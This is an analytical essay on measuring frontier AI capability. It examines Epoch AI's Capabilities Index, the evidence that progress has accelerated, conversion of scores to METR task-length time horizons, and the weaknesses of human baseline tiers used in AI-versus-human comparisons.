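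| Claim | With a new zero and unit | On the exponential scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 scores above GPT-5 | Holds | Holds |
| Non-reasoning models took five months to pass o1-mini | Holds | Holds |
| The record rises by 14 points a year | Number changes | Fails: the yearly gain keeps growing |
| The record rises 2.3 times as fast as before | Holds | Ratio changes |
| The trend since September 2024 is a straight line | Holds | Fails |

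The acceleration can still be described by expected benchmark results instead of capability, because those results are the same on either scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a rise of 6 points a year multiplies the leading AI models' odds by 1.6 each year, and a rise of 14 points multiplies them by about 3. It is still unclear whether the faster growth is real and how many subjects it covers.

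Several estimates agree on the rough size of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which extends the data back to December 2021, puts progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. These estimates share much of the same data, so they are not independent. In simulated data without any acceleration, the method used by Ho and colleagues also falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

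Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data. It found that progress had sped up on the ECI, on an index of mathematics tests and on the logarithm of the length of tasks that AI models can finish. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, but other accelerating curves did nearly as well. On a fourth measure, based only on WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

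The WeirdML result is harder to dismiss than the choice of scale, because Epoch AI built that index with the same kind of S-shaped curve. The result may reflect WeirdML's tight limits, which allow five attempts at working code and no outside tools, or the fact that only about a year of its data predates reasoning models. But the three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically and developers can use those checks to train models. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger in those subjects than in capability generally.

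The latest record, set by Fable 5.2, adds little to this. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to mid-November 2026, gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that interval, and its score comes from the revised method, which is newer than the trend line.

### Stating what a higher score means

Some of this dispute would be easier to settle if the people who create scores said in advance what a higher score means. Jo and Wilson (2026) ask for this in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, which first appeared in September 2025. They argue that inferring a capability from a benchmark score always relies on some theory of what capability is, even if nobody has written it down.

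One study tested seven open AI models on eight tasks and analysed the same answers in four ways. Average marks and item response theory mostly gave the same ranking, but the scores could differ. For example, one Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability score on the task with easier questions. The other two methods estimated separate skills. They gave different results for social reasoning because one of them could attribute wrong answers to missing world knowledge.

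Jo and Wilson therefore propose an "Evaluation Card", on which evaluators state what a higher score should mean, which skills the tasks involve and which sources of variation they have left out. They also recommend repeating the analysis under another theory where feasible. They argue that benchmarks rest on assumptions even when people see them as just engineering tools, for which a quick average will do, and that these assumptions matter once people cite the scores as evidence of progress.

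For the ECI, the equation supports only a narrow entry on such a card, which is that a higher score means higher expected odds of success on tasks like those in the index. Each benchmark's slope determines how much higher. Epoch AI's word "impressive" implies more than the equation supports. Repeating the trend analysis with other curves, and with an equal mix of subjects at every level of difficulty, would show how much of the change from 6 to 14 points a year depends on how the index is built.

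## Can a score be converted into the length of task an AI can finish?

A capability score would mean more to most readers if it came with a familiar quantity, such as an amount of work. Ho and colleagues tried this by matching their scores to time horizons, a measure the research non-profit METR introduced in March 2025. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

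That figure says nothing about how long GPT-5 itself works. On tasks they get right, AI models are typically several times faster than people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks. The shortest resemble looking up a fact, and longer ones involve writing a working function or training a classifier, which is a program that sorts data into categories. Each task must be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A scoring program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

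METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI models and asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

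Next, METR runs the AI model six times on each task, inside software that gives it tools. Earlier measurements used about eight runs, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model was marked successful without really doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(odds of success) = a − b × log₂(human time)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The number b determines how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles, and a is higher for stronger AI models. The curve has the same S shape as the ECI's, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long it took people. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages.

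*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, notes that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. That point and the 50% time horizon of 137 minutes determine the whole curve. Between 25 and 137 minutes, task length doubles about 2.45 times and the logarithm of the odds falls from 1.39 to 0, so b is about 0.57. The curve then gives GPT-5 a success rate of 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks, and a 99% time horizon of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% time horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

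A 50% success rate also averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a score to minutes

Ho and colleagues took the AI models for which METR had published time horizons and chose about 60% of them at random. To these they fitted a straight line from the capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon, and they used the other 40% to check it. The R² was 0.85. Their conversion, with capability in raw units and exp(x) meaning eˣ, is

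time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a raw score of 2.65, so the bracket comes to 5.20 and the time horizon to 181 minutes. METR's figure is 137 minutes, so the converted figure is about a third too high. The table repeats the calculation for other AI models, using METR results from Nguyen and Fithian, tdo and *tdko's Shortform*.

| AI model | Raw score | Time horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
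|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 80 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The formula's estimates are roughly the right size, but the one for Claude Opus 4 is off by almost a factor of two. An R² of 0.85 is compatible with errors like that. If the AI models' time horizons typically differ from their average by a factor of four, the formula's estimates will typically be off by a factor of about 1.7.

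Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten AI models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR result, and a line can easily fit so few points well. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 shared fewer than five AI models with METR's data, and the median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had a negative R², so guessing the average every time would have been more accurate. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks.

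Epoch AI did not include METR's tasks in the index at its launch, so the scores were not simply a restatement of METR's results. This is also an advantage of the conversion, and the R² does not reflect it.

The time horizon doubles when the capability score rises by ln(2) / 3.69, or 0.19 raw units. At about 24 ECI points per raw unit, that is 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling.

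### The forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues also used the conversion to forecast. A gain of 0.55 raw units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months (they give five months in the main text and four in a footnote). At that pace, the best AI model would score about 4.4 in October 2028, which they convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

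The 17 weeks in Ho and colleagues' forecast are calendar weeks of 168 hours, which include nights and weekends, rather than working weeks of 40 hours. The upper limit of their interval is 30 weeks. Thirty working weeks correspond to a score of 4.27, which cannot be the upper limit because it is below the central forecast of 4.4. Thirty calendar weeks correspond to 4.66. At a score of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,920 hours, which is 48 working weeks but only 11 calendar weeks. Rounding probably explains the gap between 11 and 17, because a score of 4.5 gives almost 17 calendar weeks.

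METR counts only the time people spend working on a task. Seventeen calendar weeks are 2,856 hours, or about 71 working weeks of 40 hours, so the forecast is for tasks that would take a person well over a year of full-time work. Reading it as four months of office work would underestimate the task length by a factor of four.

### Predictions made before the measurement

A conversion is easier to trust if it predicts results that nobody has seen yet. In spring 2026, the statistician Alexander Barry, a consultant to both METR and Epoch AI, published *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, which predicted the time horizons of two AI models that METR had not yet reported on. Anthropic had begun to publish its own version of the index, which uses Epoch AI's method and adds results from internal benchmarks. Barry read the scores off Anthropic's chart and fitted a line relating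 them to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The R² was above 0.99 for the 50% time horizons.

| AI model | Success rate | Barry's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 18.8 hours | Not in METR's data by early October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 2.6 hours | Not in METR's data by early October 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | 40.3 hours | At least 16 hours |
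| Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 5.5 hours | More than twice the next best AI model |

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a task length of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Barry's figure of 40.3 hours lies inside that interval, but the interval is so wide that almost any serious guess would. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, had used a similar composite score to predict about 16 hours, which is also inside the interval. Donahue's line had an R² of 0.977 on 14 reasoning models. Both lines fit past data almost perfectly, yet their predictions for the same AI model differed by a factor of 2.5.

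The 80% prediction is the better test, because tasks of five or six hours are well within METR's range. But the outcome in the table comes from a post by Anthropic's Alex Albert, reported by gentic.news, that compares Mythos Preview with other AI models without giving hours, so it can't confirm or refute the predicted 5.5 hours. The METR data file used in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, accessed on 6 October, had no result to compare with the two predictions for Opus 4.7. So one of the four predictions passed a weak test, and the other three can't be judged from these sources.

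Barry also noticed that Anthropic had at first anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assigned 130 to the October 2024 version, while Epoch AI assigns 130 to the June version. The error did not affect a line fitted to Anthropic's own scores. But the two versions are 0.16 raw units apart, so putting the mislabelled scores into the public conversion would have given time horizons too short by a factor of about 1.8.

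### The ceiling of the task suite

Barry had warned that METR would probably be unable to report a time horizon as long as 40 hours. The longest task in its suite took 30 hours, and very few took more than 16. The time horizon is the task length at which an AI model's success rate falls to 50%, and METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that length to estimate it. Without them, the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data.

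Suppose a suite has ten tasks of 16 hours each, and success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5. An AI model with a time horizon of 16 hours should complete five of them, and one with a time horizon of 40 hours about seven. Their results would differ by only about two tasks, and a lucky run or a faulty scoring program could easily account for one of those.

METR's intervals widened as its estimates approached this ceiling. It estimated a time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often had to guess the human times for its longest tasks. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

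On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent AI models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

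The new suite can measure longer tasks but will still have an upper limit, because someone has to spend weeks on a task, or estimate how many weeks it would take, before it can serve as a measure. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat* calls it plausible that METR will be unable to tell whether next year's AI models have time horizons over 200 hours. Many of the alternatives it describes would not use human hours.

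### What the conversion gives for a score of 174

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the ECI, 24 points above GPT-5. At 5 points per doubling of task length, that is 4.8 doublings. METR's estimate for GPT-5 is 2 hours and 17 minutes, so Claude Fable 5.2 would reach about 64 hours, or a little over one and a half 40-hour working weeks. The original formula, with 174 converted to raw units, gives about 120 hours, or three working weeks.

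Much of the result depends on the rate of exchange between points and doublings:

| ECI points per doubling | Doublings from 150 to 174 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 146 hours |
| 5 | 4.8 | 64 hours |
| 6 | 4 | 37 hours |

Ho and colleagues had no data that could narrow this range. Their line ends at GPT-5's score, the highest they had, and a score of 174 is a full raw unit beyond that. Epoch AI has also changed its method since then, and it gave the 5-point rule only for the launch period.

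There is also evidence that the line bends. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results to estimate how hard each task was for AI models and compared this with the time humans took. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. They conclude that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes was near the start of the flat stretch. A straight line fitted across that stretch will probably underestimate how much the score must rise for each later doubling, and therefore overestimate long time horizons.

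GPT-6 Astra offers a rough check. At its November score of 169, the 5-point rule gives 32 hours and the original formula gives 57. The quoted figure of "about a working week", or 40 hours, lies between them, so the conversion was still roughly right 0.8 raw units above GPT-5. But that figure is rounded and comes from a different suite of tasks.

### What the hours stand for

Even an accurate conversion would give task lengths for only a particular kind of work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people it timed had never seen the project. METR compares these people to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner, so an eight-hour time horizon does not correspond to an experienced employee's working day.

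METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the absolute horizons differed. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. AI models also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The November update includes work that requires judgment. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

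*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons converted from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the converted time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. The comparison shows that changing the type of work can affect the time horizon more than a year of progress on the index does. METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, because the companies' work differs in kind from those tasks.

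The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change all time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to about 6 ECI points. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. However, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the fitted curve lower the recent 50% time horizons and often raise the 80% ones. The doubling time is much less uncertain, and changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. The conversion is therefore more reliable for the growth in time horizons than for their length.

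### A shared trend or a lasting link?

Newer AI models tend to do better on nearly every test, so any two measures will correlate if they cover several years. Release dates alone would predict time horizons well. The random split that Ho and colleagues used does not remove this effect, because most of the models they held back were released around the same time as models they used for fitting.

Comparing AI models from the same months removes most of the shared trend, and the link between score and time horizon then looks weaker. The June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.2 on the ECI, about two points above o3. That score converts to a time horizon of 80 to 100 minutes, but METR measured 39 minutes, less than half of o3's 92.

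Specialisation is a likely reason. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than their fit predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which tests the use of images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A composite score reflects both coding and image use, while METR's suite mostly tests coding.

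The conversion could be even less accurate for a new kind of AI model. If a developer improved only a model's mathematics, its ECI score would rise but its time horizon might hardly change. A way to keep a model on track through weeks of work could lengthen its time horizon with little change in its score. There is even less reason to expect the conversion to hold for people.

A forecast from the score would have to be more accurate than one from release dates alone to show that the score adds information. Opus 4.6, released roughly two months before Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If time horizons double every four months, Mythos Preview's would be 17 hours, which agrees with METR's measurement as well as Donahue's estimate of 16 hours or Barry's of 40 does.

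## Where do people fall on the scale?

A time horizon uses people only to measure how long tasks are. In a study dated 9 March 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared AI models with people more directly, by entering groups of people into the Rosetta Stone fit as if they were AI models. The fit gave each group a capability score based on whatever benchmark results other researchers had reported for people of that kind.

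### The human tiers

The Lab sorted the published human results into four tiers. An Average Human is a non-specialist, often a crowd worker paid to do small tasks online. A Skilled Generalist, such as a PhD student in another subject, has an advanced education outside the field of the test. A Domain Expert is a PhD-level specialist or a professional in the field. Top Performers are elite mathematicians, the top 5% of test-takers, or whoever has the best result on record. The Lab also scored committees, which combine several people from one tier by majority vote or by averaging team scores.

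| Human tier | Raw score | Approximate ECI | When the leading AI models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | 96 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | 120 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | 144 | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | 154 | No date given |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | 191 | October 2027 (forecast) |

In the same fit, the Skilled Generalist scores just below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and the Domain Expert is level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, the strongest AI model in the data, scores 2.81.

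The ECI column is a rough conversion that sets GPT-5 at 150 and each raw unit at 24 points. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper, so the Lab's scale differs slightly from that of Ho and colleagues. The conversion puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144, two or three points below its score in Epoch AI's data.

The Lab got the dates by drawing a straight line through the scores of the top three AI models at each point in time and finding where it crosses each tier. The line rises by about 0.8 raw units a year, faster than the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues found. If scores rose by 0.55 a year from May 2025, AI models would reach the Top Performer's score around the end of 2028.

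The faster line has been accurate so far. It gives 3.77 for mid-November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 converts to about 3.81. That is well above the committee of experts and about 17 ECI points below the Top Performer. When the Lab wrote, the leading AI models were only approaching the committee's level.

The Lab gives the October 2027 forecast a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the trend line but not in the Top Performer's score of 4.53. An error of about 0.34 raw units in that score would shift the forecast by five months, which is as far as the interval extends in either direction.

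The scores have margins of error too, but these don't measure how much the scores would change with a different sample of people. The Lab used Ho and colleagues' method, shifting each score until the fit's total error rose by 5%. It calls the resulting range a 95% confidence interval, although a 5% increase in error is not the same as a 5% chance of being wrong.

### The eight removed benchmarks

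The Lab got these scores after removing 8 of the original 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. The Lab describes these benchmarks as deliberately easy for people, and most of them test common sense or use visual puzzles. WinoGrande had set the zero point of the original scale, so the Lab replaced it with ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

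When the Lab put the eight benchmarks back, Average Humans scored higher than both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts.

The reversal occurs because the groups took different tests. The fit estimates a benchmark's difficulty mainly from AI models' scores on it, so a puzzle that AI models fail counts as hard even if nearly all people can solve it. Most of the Average Human results come from such puzzles, while Skilled Generalists mainly took hard technical tests, such as the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond.

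A calculation with one benchmark per group shows how strong the effect is. On ARC-AGI, with Epoch AI's difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21, the Average Human's 77% corresponds to a score of 151, one point above GPT-5. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1, and their raw scores in the Rosetta Stone paper are 1.77 and 2.28. A rough curve through these two points has a difficulty of 1.76 and a slope of about 2.4.

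| Group | Benchmark | Result | ECI from that benchmark alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | ARC-AGI | 77% | 151 |
| Domain Expert | GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 144 |
| Skilled Generalist | GPQA Diamond | 21.9% | 116 |

The order is absurd, because a chemist with a PhD can presumably solve the visual puzzles too. But no Domain Expert in the Lab's data had taken ARC-AGI, and no Average Human had taken GPQA Diamond, so the table had no results that could correct the order.

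To test this explanation, the Lab filled in the missing results by assuming that Skilled Generalists and experts would score 100% on any benchmark where average people had scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved back above the Average Human, but the Average Human's score was still implausibly high. The Lab thinks this is because average people have no results on the hard benchmarks, and that real data would probably fix the problem.

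Removing the eight benchmarks is defensible, since their difficulty for AI models is a poor guide to their difficulty for people. But the sensible order of the tiers is then weak evidence for the method, because the Lab left out the tests that would have disrupted that order. The removal also discards most of the data on ordinary people, leaving two of the seven Average Human results, or three if TriviaQA counts. The Lab lists TriviaQA both as removed and among the human results it used.

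### The people behind the scores

With so few results per tier, each one has a large influence on the score.

| Human tier | Results in the main analysis |
|---|---|
| Average Human | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, possibly TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled Generalist | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% |
| Domain Expert | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
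| Top Performer | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

The Average Human's two certain results imply very different scores, so its score of 0.55 is a compromise that describes neither group of crowd workers well. ScienceQA had a difficulty of 0.776 on the original scale. If it stayed near that value, a group with a score of 0.55 should get less than 50%, but the crowd workers got 88.4%. On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, crowd workers got 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The two groups also differed, since the ScienceQA workers had finished high school and passed qualifying examples first.

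The MATH scores for the Skilled Generalist (40%) and the Top Performer (90%) each come from one person. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave six university students one hour to solve 20 random competition problems, calculating by hand (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The students got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right.

The Lab used the lowest result, from a computer science PhD student who doesn't like mathematics, for the Skilled Generalist. It used the result of a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad for the Top Performer. The six students averaged 72%.

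Twenty problems are too few to measure even one person's accuracy precisely. A score of 18 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%, and a score of 8 out of 20 has one of about 22% to 61%. The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that an expert with enough time should in theory get everything right. They offered the figures as a rough comparison.

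The students' problems also came from all five difficulty levels of MATH, whereas the fit uses AI models' results on Level 5, which Epoch AI (2024) describes as the hardest part of the benchmark. The students would probably have done worse on Level 5 alone, so this mismatch makes people look stronger than they are.

Some of the removed benchmarks had even smaller samples. The 100% on VPCT, a test of visual physics, comes from three volunteers, and the 83.7% on SimpleBench comes from nine people.

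The tiers are also unstable. In its successor study, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the Lab reclassified the medallist as a Domain Expert and moved the 89.8% on MMLU from Domain Expert to a new tier for top high-school students. The 89.8% is an estimate that MMLU's makers based on the 95th percentile of student results, not a score anyone achieved.

### Two expert results on one test

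GPQA Diamond has the best-documented expert results. Experts who answered the questions for the benchmark's makers scored 81.2%, and PhDs whom OpenAI recruited later scored 69.7%.

The distance between these results on the scale, in raw units, is the difference in their log-odds divided by the benchmark's slope. The log-odds are ln(0.812 / 0.188) = 1.46 for 81.2% and ln(0.697 / 0.303) = 0.83 for 69.7%, a difference of 0.63.

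| Slope of GPQA Diamond | Distance in raw units | Months of progress at 0.55 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the value fixed for WinoGrande) | 0.63 | 14 |
| 2.4 (the rough curve through GPT-4o and o1) | 0.27 | 6 |
| 5 (as steep as ARC-AGI) | 0.13 | 3 |

At a slope of 1, choosing one group of experts over another makes a difference equal to more than a year of progress by the leading AI models. Using the rough curve, the difference is about half a year, which is still more than half the distance between the Domain Expert and the committee of experts.

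Whether o1 had reached expert level also depends on which group of experts it is compared with. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 was the first AI model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. Its score of 77.3% was higher than that of OpenAI's own experts but lower than the 81.2% scored by the earlier experts. OpenAI added that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

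The way the questions were chosen probably explains part of the difference. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how GPQA's makers started with 448 questions. On that full set, experts got 65%, and skilled non-experts got 34% after spending over half an hour on average with free access to the web. For the Diamond set, the makers kept 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had answered wrongly. (The experts' 81.2% shows that they must have allowed some exceptions.)

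Diamond's questions were chosen by how the first experts and the non-experts answered them, so the experts look better, and the non-experts worse, than they would on new questions of the same difficulty. OpenAI's experts had no part in the selection, so their 69.7% is probably a better estimate of expert performance.

The same selection helps explain why Skilled Generalists scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. They had PhDs or were studying for them, and they had an incentive to do well, but the test's makers had kept questions because such people got them wrong. The original fit doesn't correct for guessing, so someone who answered at random would rank above them on this test.

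### Committees and champions

The evidence is weakest for the two highest tiers. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, which describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About forty people, roughly half of them strong undergraduates and half subject experts, competed in eight teams. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI.

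The average team solved 19% of the problems. The 35% counts every problem that at least one of the eight teams solved, so it doesn't fit the Lab's definition of a committee score, which is a majority vote or an average team score. Epoch AI calls 35% a bit too optimistic because it gives people up to eight attempts per problem, while the AI model had one. Epoch AI puts human performance in the competition at 20 to 30%.

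The competition held people back in some ways. Each team lacked an expert in at least one of the four advanced fields, and survey respondents spent an average of about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem. But the competition also helped participants, because the organisers chose problems to suit their knowledge. Adjusting for the mix of difficulty in the whole benchmark raises the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. Epoch AI doubts this adjustment because it would also give the AI model o4-mini 37%, almost twice the 19% the model scored on the full benchmark.

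The committee's other result, 79.6% on PRBench Finance, probably measures agreement between experts rather than how well people did the benchmark's professional finance tasks. The Lab itself describes the figure as agreement between human experts. According to *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote a list of marking criteria for each task, and a separate group of experts checked those criteria. If the 79.6% comes from that check, it measures how often experts agreed about marking.

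The medallist's 90% on MATH makes the Top Performer's score of 4.53 hard to explain, because o1 has a raw score of only 2.28 even though OpenAI reports that it got 94.8% on MATH. The top player's 90% on GeoBench must therefore have raised the score. The fit can accommodate this because a very high score predicts nearly 100% on MATH, which is only about ten percentage points above the medallist's result.

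GeoBench tests whether AI models can tell which country an image shows. So the forecast that AI models will match the best people in October 2027 seems to depend mostly on one player's skill at recognising places. If that player had scored 85%, the tier would be 0.46 raw units lower at a slope of 1, and the forecast date would be about seven months earlier. That shift is larger than the forecast's interval, which extends five months on either side.

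### What a human baseline should report

The Lab acknowledges that sample sizes, incentives, time limits and access to tools vary widely between the studies it used. It also cites a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, which found existing human baselines neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support robust comparisons with AI. The Lab recommends the paper's checklist as a standard for describing the people tested.

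*HumanVQA* (2026) found the same lack of detail in reports on tests that combine images and text. Of the 101 reports it examined, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

Conditions differ so much that "human performance" can mean quite different things:

| Human baseline | People | Time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Six students, each working alone | One hour for 20 problems | None |
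| GPQA, non-experts | Skilled people from other fields | Over 30 minutes per question on average | The web |
| FrontierMath | About 40 people in eight teams | Four and a half hours for 23 problems | The web and code |

Time and tools can change a result as much as expertise does. The medallist would probably have scored 100% on MATH with a calculator, since both errors were in arithmetic. Incentives also matter, because a low score may partly reflect a lack of effort if participants aren't paid. The FrontierMath competition paid participants $150 each and offered prizes of up to $1,000.

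*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for much of this information. Developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

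Filling the gaps in the Lab's table requires new tests, not better reporting. The Lab asks for experts to take easy and medium benchmarks and for average people to take hard ones. The fit can't place the groups on one scale without these results, even though they may seem too predictable to be worth paying for.

### Which people count as "human-level"?

Even with perfect data, whether an AI model reaches human level would depend on which people it is compared with. In the FrontierMath competition, for example, everyone worked on the same problems under the same rules. The weakest team solved 13% of them, the average was 19%, the best team solved 26%, and all the teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, which was more than the average team and one problem fewer than the best team.

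On the Lab's scale, AI reaches "human level" in December 2022 when compared with the Average Human, but almost five years later, in October 2027, when compared with the Top Performer.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues for comparing AI models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks rely on knowledge that people usually gain through schooling. The sample should cover the full range of human ability, and participants should get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI model. Few of the Lab's Average Human results meet this standard, since most come from crowd workers or small groups of volunteers.

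An expert baseline is useful for a different comparison, such as whether an AI model's answers are as accurate as a specialist's. But the Domain Expert tier combines specialists from different fields, so it doesn't correspond to any single person. On GPQA Diamond, biologists answered the biology questions and physicists answered the physics questions. A chemist counts as a Domain Expert in chemistry but as a Skilled Generalist in physics, where the Skilled Generalist tier scored 21.9%. An AI model that matches the Domain Expert tier across the whole test therefore outscores any individual expert answering every question alone.

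Using committees raises the human standard further, and the comparison is fair only if the AI model gets similar help. If eight teams pool their solved problems, the model should get eight attempts. The best human score on record is useful for judging whether any person can still outperform the model, but that record rises as more people take the test, even if nobody becomes more skilled.

### The objection from employment

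When the Lab posted its study on LessWrong, one reader objected that its claims clearly couldn't be true, because average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The reader found the tier names confusing and thought the study actually showed that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR's work had already made obvious.

The Lab replied that reaching the Domain Expert's score doesn't mean an AI model can replace experts at work. Real jobs involve ambiguity, social context and long stretches of repeated work, which benchmarks deliberately leave out. But it defended the comparison itself, arguing that real experts took these tests in limited time and did worse than the leading AI models.

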